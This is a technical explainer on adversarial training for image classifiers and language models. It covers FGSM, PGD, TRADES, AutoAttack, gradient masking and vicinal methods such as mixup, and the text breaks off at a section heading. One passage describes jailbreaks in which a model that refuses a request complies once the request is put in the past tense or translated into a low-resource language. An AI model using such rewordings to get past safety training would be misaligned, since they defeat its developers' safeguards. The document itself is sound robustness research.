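# Training distributions for adversarial fine-tuning: how the data that teach robustness are generated and chosen

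## What are adversarial examples, and why does the training distribution matter?

An adversarial example is an input altered or constructed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. The best-known examples are photographs with a faint pattern of noise added, which look the same to a person but which the model identifies as a different object, often with high confidence. The equivalent for a chatbot is a jailbreak, a prompt worded to make the model give help its developer trained it to refuse. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a very simple model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images, and 99% after they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range in the most damaging direction. People can still read digits altered that much.

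The most studied defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples against a model as it learns and trains it to answer them correctly. Adversarial fine-tuning does the same to an already trained model. Developers using either method don't know in advance which inputs an attacker will send, so they train on substitutes. These can be the worst point a search finds near each training example, random points around it, or new data from a generative model. The choice of substitute determines the training distribution, which is the rule that produces the training inputs, and much of what the model can withstand depends on it.

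### Boundaries, margins and budgets

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers, gives each class a score, and picks the class with the highest score. In CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, an image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x holds 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space, which the classifier divides into regions, each belonging to a class. The decision boundary is the set of points where the classifier's answer switches from one class to another, and an example's margin is its distance from the nearest point of that boundary. A correctly classified image has an adversarial example if its margin is smaller than the largest change an attacker may make.

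The threat model states which changes the attacker may make. In the most common one, the attacker may change every number in the image by at most ε, the perturbation budget. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs. An ordinary image file stores brightness in 255 steps, so 8/255 means eight steps. Earlier papers chose these budgets to be small enough that the true label should not change. The budgets exclude many changes a real attacker could make, such as rotating a picture, recolouring it or putting a sticker on the object. Croce and colleagues therefore treat robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient for security.

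Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged both over the 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists at 8/255, and got 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust. On average, then, attacks cause additional errors on about a third of the test set, even though these models were built to resist them. The models also gave up an average of 7.59 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design.

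### From ordinary risk to robust risk

Training needs a loss, L(θ, x, y), a number that grows as a model with parameters θ does worse on input x with correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. Ordinary training aims for a low risk, meaning a low average loss over the distribution q from which inputs and labels come:

R(θ) = E[ L(θ, x, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from q.

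Developers have only n examples from q, not q itself, so they minimise the average loss over those examples, which is called the empirical risk. This works well for ordinary accuracy but gives no protection against an attacker, because none of the examples have been tampered with.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the average. Write Δ for the set of changes δ that the threat model allows. The population robust risk is

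R_pop(θ) = E[ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from q,

and its empirical version, which is what training can work on, is

R_emp(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ).

The formula nests two problems. The attacker's problem is the inner maximum, finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The developer's is the outer one, choosing θ so that even this worst loss is small. The formula is useful because a small loss at the worst allowed point guarantees a small loss at all the others, so no attack within Δ can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A defence built against a list of known attacks has no such guarantee. But the guarantee requires the true maximum, and nobody can be sure of having found it for a neural network.

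### A linear example

A model with no hidden layers shows why tiny changes can do so much. Suppose it computes a score w·x + b from the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image and answers "cat" when the score is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Let every weight have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker, with a budget of 8/255, lowers each number that has a positive weight and raises each number that has a negative one. Each change takes only about 0.0003 off the score, but all 3,072 changes pull the same way. The total is ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

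(8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96.

The cat image's score falls from 0.5 to −0.46, so the classifier labels it a dog. No value in the image has changed by more than about 3% of its range, which is too little for a viewer to notice. The image's margin, measured by the largest change to any single value, was 0.5 ÷ 30.72, or roughly 4/255, half the change the attacker was allowed. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that as images get larger, the cap on each pixel stays the same while the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels.

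If a coin toss decides the direction of each change instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by about ε × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017, some 55 times less than before. Random noise of the same size hardly ever comes near the point an attacker would choose, so it makes poor training data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a neural network for handwritten digits, which misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples without any defence. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise, whereas training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%. The attack in that test took only a single step, so 17.9% understates the error a stronger attack would cause, but this is unlikely to explain the large gap between training on adversarial examples and training on noise.

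For the linear model, the inner maximum can be computed without a search. The worst-case perturbation lowers the score in favour of the correct class by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and one can train on that expression directly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts doubt on the proposal by Goodfellow and colleagues that deep networks fail for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear models. Its measurements show that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in different linear pieces of the network, and that the network bends more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. Many small changes to the input can still add up to a large change in the output, but no single formula gives the worst point for a deep network, so the attacker and the developer both have to search for it.

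### Two errors that a training distribution can make

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, trace the weakness of adversarially trained language models to two separate errors. One is approximation error: the training data cover too little of the true distribution q. The other is optimisation error: the search fails to find the worst point near each example. A little algebra shows how they combine. Let R_att be the average loss at the points that the attack actually found during training, which is the only one of these quantities a developer can observe. Then

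R_pop − R_att = (R_pop − R_emp) + (R_emp − R_att).

The first bracket is the approximation error and the second is the optimisation error. The optimisation error can never be negative, because no search can find a point with a higher loss than the maximum. The approximation error can be negative, but it is usually positive because training fits θ to the n examples, which makes the loss lower on them than on the rest of q. Both errors therefore usually make the training loss understate the risk the model will face, and neither can be detected from the training loss alone.

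Their examples of approximation error come from language models. A model may refuse a request wrapped in a computer-optimised attack string, then comply when somebody puts the same request in the past tense or translates it into a language with little training data. The reworded and translated prompts are ordinary sentences that the training set did not contain, and nobody optimised them against the model. A more thorough search around the prompts in the training set would not have found them.

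Nearly every method for choosing robust training data is meant to reduce one of these two errors. Stronger attacks during training reduce the optimisation error, while extra examples, whether collected or generated, reduce the approximation error. Resources used to reduce one error are not available for the other, so choosing a training distribution involves a trade-off between them.

However, the identity takes Δ as given. A developer who picks the wrong Δ can drive both errors to zero and still be vulnerable to attacks outside it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) cites evidence that training only against attacks that cap the change to each pixel gives limited protection when the attacker measures distance another way.

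Adversarial training from scratch starts with random weights, so the decision boundary forms under attack from the beginning. Adversarial fine-tuning starts with a boundary that ordinary training has already formed, typically close to many examples, and has to move it away from them without degrading what the model can already do. Fine-tuning is attractive because it takes less compute. Every adversarial update includes a run of the attack, which means extra passes through the network, and a short final stage needs far fewer such updates than a full training run. But the fine-tuning set is usually tiny compared with the data that produced the original model, so gaps in its coverage matter more. Hu and colleagues, for example, use 1,600 generated prompts on language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters.

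### Measuring robustness

The inner maximum is also a problem at test time, because computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of useful size. Testers instead run an attack, most often some form of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the loss while staying within the budget. Each success proves that the model fails on that input, but a better attack might succeed where this one failed, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Mathematical certificates give lower bounds, but these are often far below the true value. Athalye and colleagues describe the resulting asymmetry, in which a defender has to show that no attack works but an attacker only has to show one that does.

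A weak attack can leave the bound very loose. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because its gradients don't lead the attack to the adversarial examples that still exist. This can happen by accident. For example, multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its answers, since the same class still has the highest score. But the probability it assigns to the correct class now rounds to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and an attack that follows the gradient makes no progress.

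Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. They also listed symptoms of masking. One is that one-step attacks succeed more often than attacks with many steps. Another is that attacks without access to the gradient succeed more often than attacks with access. A third is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change, although a large enough change can turn an image of one class into an image of another.

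Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. The model fails on an input if any of the four attacks succeeds. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. One model kept 89.48% accuracy under PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0.00% under PGD with the other loss. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 35.82%, far below the cross-entropy result, despite using no gradients, which is the symptom that Athalye and colleagues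 describe. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% under AutoAttack.

RobustBench applies AutoAttack to every CIFAR and ImageNet entry on its adversarial leaderboards under the same budgets, and AutoAttack was still its standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). The leaderboard excludes classifiers whose gradients are zero, that act randomly, or that run an optimisation loop before answering, because standard attacks tend to fail on these for reasons other than robustness. AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. One eligible model had a published robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and thirty restarts of Square Attack then reduced it to 7.40%. RobustBench now flags a result when Square Attack improves noticeably on the gradient-based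 attacks.

The reliability of a robust accuracy figure also depends on the code that runs the attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) scored 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. One of AutoAttack's components scored 90.9% in one code library and 26% in another. A robust accuracy figure from an unnamed implementation of PGD therefore deserves little trust.

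Attack success is loosely defined for language models. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets the model to comply. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness to small perturbations in images remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that this was the easy version of the problem because there was an explicit limit on how much an attacker could change the image and misclassification could be checked objectively. Jailbreaks have no natural limit of this kind, because harmful output is unacceptable whatever the prompt. Someone must also judge whether the output is harmful, and the judge is usually another language model. Many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when the answer would not help anyone do harm.

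## How are worst-case training examples generated?

The developer has to search for the allowed change δ that raises a deep network's loss L(θ, x + δ, y) the most. The search is guided by the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number in the image increases. Backpropagation, which computes gradients in ordinary training, also computes this gradient, in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

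### A single step

The cheapest search is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It treats the loss as a straight line near x:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓL(θ, x, y).

If no number may change by more than ε, the right-hand side is largest when every number moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The method uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so a pixel with hardly any influence on the loss changes by as much as one with a lot. The resulting perturbation is the exact worst case for a linear classifier, but for a deep network its accuracy depends on how closely a linear function approximates the loss.

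Goodfellow and colleagues trained with equal weight on the loss for the original images and the loss for images altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). They regenerated the altered images throughout training so that they worked against the current version of the model. On handwritten digits, this also reduced the error on unaltered images from 0.94% to 0.84%. On CIFAR-10 photographs, however, robust models lose accuracy on unaltered images.

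### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. In the version that Mądry and colleagues used for training, the search starts at a random point within the budget and then repeats

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y)), −ε, ε ),

where α is the step size. The clipping is the projection: it moves any number that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value.

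An image with only two numbers shows what the repetition adds. Let a and b be the changes to the two numbers as fractions of the budget, so that each lies between −1 and 1, and suppose that the loss rises by 2a + b − 3ab. The gradient is then (2 − 3b, 1 − 3a). At the original image it is (2, 1), so FGSM raises both numbers by the full budget, to a = b = 1. The loss then rises by 2 + 1 − 3 = 0, although either change alone would have raised it.

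Now run PGD with steps of half the budget from the random start (0.2, −0.3), where the loss has risen by 0.28.

- Step 1: the gradient is (2.9, 0.4). Both signs are positive, so the search moves to (0.7, 0.2), and the rise is 1.18.
- Step 2: the gradient is now (1.4, −1.1). The second sign has flipped, so the step leads to (1.2, −0.3). The first number is over budget, clipping returns it to 1, and the rise at (1, −0.3) is 2.6.

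Two more steps reach (1, −1), where the rise is 4, the highest possible. A different start can lead to a smaller rise. From (−0.2, 0.8), the same procedure stops at (−1, 1), where the rise is only 2, because every small allowed move from there reduces it.

Such local maxima could have made PGD useless for training. To check, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The searches ended at many places far apart from each other, but with nearly the same loss and no outliers. The team conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher losses, and therefore that a model robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They compared these end points only for the cross-entropy loss, but they also attacked their trained networks using a different loss, which caused fewer errors than their strongest attack on cross-entropy.

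### Using the worst point to update the model

Once the search has produced a point x + δ*, the developer computes the gradient of the loss there with respect to θ and updates the model as in ordinary training. This treats δ* as fixed, although the worst point generally moves when θ changes. Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives conditions under which the shortcut is correct. Write φ(θ) for the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over Δ. If Δ is closed and bounded, the gradient with respect to θ exists and varies continuously, and there is exactly one worst point δ*, then

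∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

Intuitively, when θ changes slightly, the worst point either stays where it is or moves in directions along which the loss is flat, so its movement does not affect the loss to first order.

Neural networks don't meet these conditions. Most contain units whose gradient jumps at certain inputs. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on such an input, and this seems the least worrying of the violations. PGD also returns a local maximum, which may not be the worst point. Mądry and colleagues respond that the update still reduces the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, which is true but doesn't ensure a lower loss at other points within the budget. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes how an imperfect search can produce a useless update, including a case where the update direction is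 zero and training cannot proceed.

Overlooking the remaining condition, that there is only one worst point, led to a mistake. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that the gradient at any worst point gives a direction that reduces the robust loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. With two parameters, for example, two equally bad points could have gradients (1, 1) and (−2, 1) with respect to θ. A step of size η against the first gradient reduces the loss at the first point by 2η but raises it by η at the second, so the maximum goes up however small η is. Moving θ in the direction (0, −1) would have reduced both losses. In their proof, Mądry and colleagues showed that the robust loss rises along the gradient and concluded that it must fall in the opposite direction. That doesn't follow where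 two worst points tie, because φ has a kink there.

Exact ties are presumably rare, but PGD ends at widely separated points with almost equal losses, which suggests that near-ties are common. At ordinary learning rates, a near-tie can do the same damage. Latorre and colleagues propose computing the update from several adversarial examples of the same image. On CIFAR-10, this made robustness rise faster early in training than PGD did. However, PGD training still gave better results on networks that combine the standard kinked units (ReLUs) with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values, and they write that current theory cannot explain why. The case for the usual update therefore rests mainly on experiments, such as those of Mądry and colleagues, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training.

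### The choices that define the training distribution

The points a model learns from depend on the attack's settings, including the norm, which is how the threat model measures the size of a change. The formulas above use the sign of the gradient because they cap the change to each number separately. If the cap applies instead to the Euclidean length of the whole change, the best step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε, as *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) notes. For a gradient of (2, 1) and a budget of 1, that step is (0.89, 0.45) instead of (1, 1). Training examples made this way concentrate the change on the most influential pixels instead of spreading it evenly over the image.

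The budget sets how far the training points lie from the originals. It also affects how much the search method matters. When ε is small, the loss is often so close to linear that, according to Mądry and colleagues, FGSM finds nearly the same points as PGD. Developers usually apply one budget to every image. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Alignment* that varying the perturbation strength for training examples near the decision boundary barely changes robustness, so some images may not need the full budget.

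The number of steps had the largest effect in the founding experiments. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 in three ways, with ε = 8/255, and tested each version on all 10,000 test images. PGD training used seven steps of 2/255.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
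| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network did better on attacked images than on clean ones, which is a warning sign. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces such a narrow set of perturbations that the network can overfit to them, leaving it with no resistance to any others. Later work found that single-step training can succeed if the step starts from a random point, though training sometimes collapses abruptly partway through.

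PGD examples are also harder to fit, and a small network may not have enough capacity to fit them. A narrower CIFAR-10 network reached only 79.4% clean accuracy and 43.7% robust accuracy with the same training. On handwritten digits, the smallest networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they learned the task normally from clean images.

The attack can maximize a different loss from the one that training minimizes. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so a higher value doesn't always mean a wrong answer. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 to three classes after one allowed change, and 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 after another, where the first class is correct. The cross-entropy is 0.92 after the first change and 0.80 after the second, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy selects the first, even though only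 the second causes an error. An attack that maximizes the margin loss, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class, would select the second.

In tests by Croce and Hein on 43 models, one version of PGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84% when it maximised cross-entropy and to 50.42% when it maximised the margin loss, so attacks using cross-entropy missed some errors. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) addresses this problem in training. It starts from the number of errors and derives a method in which the attacker and the developer optimise different objectives. The method's reported robustness matches the best existing methods and doesn't decline late in training. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora similarly let the attack maximise a quantity that never exceeds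 the error count, and prove that PGD then converges for two-layer networks.

Developers also decide whether to keep clean images in the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues gave them half the weight, while Mądry and colleagues replaced every image with its adversarial version. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) learn a distribution of damaging changes around each image rather than looking for a single worst point.

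### What the search costs

An ordinary training update takes one forward and one backward pass per image. PGD with N steps adds N more of each, so the seven-step training that Mądry and colleagues used takes eight times as many passes as ordinary training. The developer can't save the examples for reuse, because they target a model that changes with every update. Restarting the search several times per image would multiply the number of passes again, but Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in it, since each image gets a new random start the next time it is used.

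Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, measured how much faster single-step adversarial training could be. FGSM from a random start needs two forward and two backward passes per image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, combined with other techniques for fast training, it took about 12 minutes and gave 46.06% robust accuracy with the best step size, against a PGD attack with 50 steps and 10 restarts. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups took 69 minutes and gave 50.69%. FGSM training was therefore 4.6 points less robust in this like-for-like comparison, although they describe it as just as effective as PGD training, which is true relative to the roughly 46% reported in earlier papers. "Free" adversarial training, which they also tested, reached 46.18% in 21 minutes. It uses a single backward pass to get the gradients for both the image and the model, and repeats each batch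 several times so that the perturbation can build up.

### TRADES: the model's own prediction as the target

In all the methods so far, the model learns to give the perturbed image the original label. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, chose a different target, starting from a way to split up robust error, the share of inputs on which an attack within the budget succeeds. Each such input is either misclassified before the attacker does anything, or classified correctly but so close to the decision boundary that an allowed change can push it across. Hence

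robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Counts of errors have no useful gradient, so Zhang and colleagues replace each term with a smooth loss. Write p(x) for the list of probabilities that the model gives the classes, and D(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ for the cross-entropy between two such lists. Their method, TRADES, minimises

E[ L(θ, x, y) + (1/λ) · max over δ in Δ of D( p(x), p(x + δ) ) ].

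The first term of the TRADES loss trains the model to classify clean images correctly. The second, weighted by 1/λ, penalises the largest change in the prediction that an attacker can cause, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues prove that an objective of this kind gives an upper bound on the robust error, and that no tighter bound holds for every data distribution. The multi-class version is a heuristic extension. TRADES uses PGD to search for the largest change. It first adds a little random noise to the clean image, because without it the clean and perturbed predictions would be identical and the gradient would be zero.

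Suppose a model gives an ambiguous photograph a 60% probability of being a cat, and an attack reduces this to 30%. Training on the hard label pushes the prediction for the attacked image towards 100%, whereas the second term of TRADES pushes it back towards the original 60%. The second term uses no label, so it also works with unlabelled images. But when the prediction for the original image is wrong, the second term pulls the prediction for the attacked image towards the same wrong answer, and only the first term counteracts this.

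Zhang and colleagues argue that accuracy and robustness can conflict in principle, and illustrate this with inputs on a line whose true label alternates at intervals of length ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but an attacker can flip all its answers. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error and a robust error of 50%. The attacker in this example can move an input far enough to change its true label. The budgets for CIFAR-10 are meant to be too small for that, so the example doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable for photographs. Their experiments do show a conflict in the networks they trained. As 1/λ rose from 0.1 to 5 on a medium-sized network, robust accuracy rose from 26.53% to 50.64% and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%.

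In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a wide network with ten attack steps and ε = 0.031, slightly under 8/255. With 1/λ = 6, the model had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The model of Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% under the same attack. They also trained models with three earlier methods. The first penalised the gap between the perturbed prediction and the true label, and reached 85.25% clean and 45.89% robust accuracy, which suggests that the choice of target accounts for much of the gain. The second compared clean and perturbed predictions, as TRADES does, but perturbed the images with random noise instead of searching, and had a robust accuracy of 0.15%. The third penalised the gradient of the loss and had a robust accuracy of 0%.

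Stronger attacks later reduced these figures without changing the ranking. Croce and Hein measured 53.08% for the TRADES model under AutoAttack, and its lead over the model of Mądry and colleagues shrank only from 9.6 points to 9.0. Extra steps explain little of the drop, since Zhang and colleagues had already run PGD for 1,000 steps and lowered the TRADES figure only from 56.61% to 56.43%. One of AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, which still attacks cross-entropy, lowered it to 55.28%. The other, which targets nine wrong classes in turn with a loss based on the gaps between class scores, lowered it to 53.10%.

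## What is vicinal risk minimisation, and does it make models robust?

PGD and TRADES search the neighbourhood of each training example for the worst-case point. Vicinal risk minimisation, an older idea that requires less computation, is to train on the neighbourhood as a whole, usually by drawing random points from it. Vapnik sketched it in 1999, and Chapelle, Weston and colleagues developed it in *Vicinal Risk Minimization* (2000). They wanted to improve accuracy on ordinary test data, not to defend against attacks. Later researchers used the principle to pursue robustness, partly because it avoids the computation needed to run attacks during training.

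### A density in place of each point

Ordinary training treats the n examples as if they were the whole distribution q, with a spike of probability 1/n at each example and nothing in between. Chapelle and colleagues replace the spike at xᵢ with a density Pᵢ spread over its vicinity, and keep the label. Training then minimises the vicinal risk

R_vic(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ L(θ, x̃, yᵢ) ], with x̃ drawn from Pᵢ.

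The obvious choice of density is a Gaussian centred on xᵢ, with a standard deviation σ that sets the size of the neighbourhood. At σ = 0 the formula reduces to the empirical risk. The density can also extend further in some directions than in others. For example, adding shifted and rotated copies of each handwritten character to the training set amounts to using a density that stretches along changes that don't alter which character it is. Much ordinary data augmentation is therefore a form of vicinal risk minimisation.

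Chapelle and colleagues argue that the method can succeed either because the densities estimate q well or because the model is too simple to overfit. A strength in one can make up for a weakness in the other. They admit that they have no full theory of this. *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle* (2018) later assumed that the model's output cannot change too abruptly and proved bounds that depend on both the vicinity and the class of models, which supports the original argument. The bounds concern average performance on new data, so they do not guarantee performance on inputs chosen by an attacker.

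### Smoothing the data smooths the loss

Averaging the loss over noisy copies of an example gives the same number as first averaging the loss function over the noise and then evaluating it at the original example. Chapelle and colleagues state this as an identity. Write N for the Gaussian density, P_emp for the distribution with spikes, and * for convolution, which here means averaging over Gaussian shifts. Then

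average of L over (N * P_emp) = average of (N * L) over P_emp.

For simple models the smoothed loss has a closed form, so nobody has to draw any noise. Take a linear model that predicts w·x + b and pays the squared error. Noise η with mean zero and variance σ² in each coordinate gives

E[ (w·(x + η) + b − y)² ] = (w·x + b − y)² + σ²‖w‖².

The right-hand side is the cost function of ridge regression, a method from 1970 that penalises large weights, so training a linear model on inputs with added Gaussian noise is equivalent to ridge regression.

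Suppose a linear classifier is judged by its number of errors, and an example lies on the correct side of the boundary at a distance m. Noise carries the example across with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For examples at distances 1 and 2, the probabilities are 15.9% and 2.3% when σ = 1, so both examples influence where the best boundary lies. When σ = 0.25, the probabilities are about 3 in 100,000 and 6 in 10¹⁶, so the nearer example accounts for practically all the risk. As σ shrinks towards zero, the boundary that minimises the risk approaches that of the hard-margin support vector machine, which is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Tong and Koller proved this for data that a flat boundary can separate. Setting σ to zero before minimising instead gives the empirical risk, which is equally low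 for every boundary that separates the data.

The limit favours a large smallest margin, which robustness requires, but it relies on exact values for very small probabilities. The formula gives these values for a linear model. With a neural network, we have to estimate the average from random draws, and at four standard deviations from the boundary only about one draw in 30,000 produces an error.

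Chapelle and colleagues tried the method with linear classifiers on a breast-cancer dataset of 589 examples with 30 measurements each. One version used the same σ for every example. The adaptive version made σ proportional to the average distance to the five nearest training examples, so the densities were wider where data were sparse. The test errors below are averages over 100 runs.

| Method | 10 training examples | 20 | 40 | 80 |
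|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-margin machine | 11.3% | 8.3% | 6.3% | 5.4% |
| Soft-margin machine | 11.1% | 7.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Vicinal, fixed σ | 10.8% | 6.9% | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| Vicinal, adaptive σ | 9.6% | 6.6% | 4.8% | 3.7% |

The adaptive version outperforms the hard-margin machine by 1.7 points with both 10 and 80 training examples. The soft-margin machine, which tolerates some training examples on the wrong side of the margin, is a fairer comparison. The adaptive version's lead over it shrinks from 1.5 points with 10 examples to 0.3 with 80, which suggests that good neighbourhoods help most when data are scarce.

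The same paper extends the method to unlabelled data by using the model's prediction at each unlabelled point as the label for its neighbours. With 20 labelled points from two overlapping bell curves, adding 100 unlabelled ones reduced the error from 5.0% to 4.3%. TRADES later did much the same, but searched for the neighbour instead of drawing it at random.

### Gaussian and mixup vicinities

A more general vicinity is a joint distribution ν(x̃, ỹ | xᵢ, yᵢ) over virtual inputs and virtual labels. In the Gaussian vicinity, x̃ = xᵢ + η with Gaussian noise η, and the label stays at yᵢ. Keeping the label fixed assumes that all neighbours belong to the same class as xᵢ.

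Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, dropped that assumption. Their vicinity blends two training examples and their labels in the same proportion:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

The partner j is a random training example, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1 from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With λ = 0.7, blending a cat image with a dog image gives a superimposed picture labelled "70% cat, 30% dog". At α = 1, all proportions are equally likely. A small α puts most draws near 0 or 1, so nearly every virtual image closely resembles one of the originals. Training on these blends tends to make the prediction change linearly between examples.

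Mixup works well for its original purpose, reducing the CIFAR-10 test error of a wide residual network from 3.8% to 2.7%. When Zhang, Cisse and colleagues replaced half of the training labels with random ones, a smaller network ended training with a test error of 44.6% without mixup and 12.7% with it. By contrast, Gaussian noise made little difference to clean test error at σ = 0.05 and raised it from about 5% to 7% at σ = 0.2. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond*, trace the spread of mixup to text, speech and graphs, and describe variants such as CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another.

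Label smoothing, which moves a little of the label's weight from the correct class to the others, also fits the general form. *Robust Regularization with Adversarial Labelling of Perturbed Samples* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that label smoothing spreads only the label, Gaussian noise spreads only the input, and mixup spreads both.

### Why random neighbours miss the worst case

If a vicinity lies entirely within the allowed changes Δ and keeps the labels, the average loss over it cannot exceed the maximum loss over Δ, so a model with a low robust risk also has a low vicinal risk. But a model with a low vicinal risk can still have a high robust risk, especially in high dimensions.

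In the linear example with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, random changes moved the cat image's score of 0.5 by only about 0.017, roughly a 55th of what the attacker could achieve. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 gives the same figure. This noise and the attacker's change have almost the same Euclidean length, about 1.74, so the difference comes from their direction. To flip the answer, the noise would have to lower the score by 0.5, or about 29 standard deviations of the score change. The probability of this is less than 1 in 10¹⁸⁰, so drawing more samples would not help in practice. Larger noise would flip the answer more often, but σ would have to be about 0.7 for one draw in ten to do so. The whole range of each colour value is only 1, so little of the photograph would be recognisable.

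The ridge formula also lets us compare how strongly noise and worst-case perturbations penalise the weights during training. If a linear model with these weights fits an example exactly, Gaussian noise adds σ²‖w‖² ≈ 0.0003 to the squared error, while the worst allowed perturbation adds (ε Σ|wₖ|)² ≈ 0.93, which is 3,072 times as much. Training with noise therefore moves the weights in a useful direction, but only very slightly. This fits the near-zero robust accuracy of the random-noise method in the TRADES experiments.

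Random neighbourhoods are better suited to disturbances such as blur, frost or sensor noise, which do not depend on the model and so do not target its weaknesses. Mangla, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *On the benefits of defining vicinal distributions in latent space*, blend images in the compressed representation of a generative model instead of pixel by pixel, and report better accuracy than ordinary mixup on images corrupted in these ways.

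Vicinal risk minimisation can also use a maximum instead of an average over part of the vicinity. Guo and colleagues keep random blends of the inputs but choose the label that gives the highest loss within a small budget. They find this label without a search, by moving the allowed weight from the correct class to the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. They report much more robustness than other regularisers provide. The resulting loss is an upper bound on the average loss over the labels, but not on the loss over nearby inputs, from which an attacker chooses.

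### Mixup against one step and against ten

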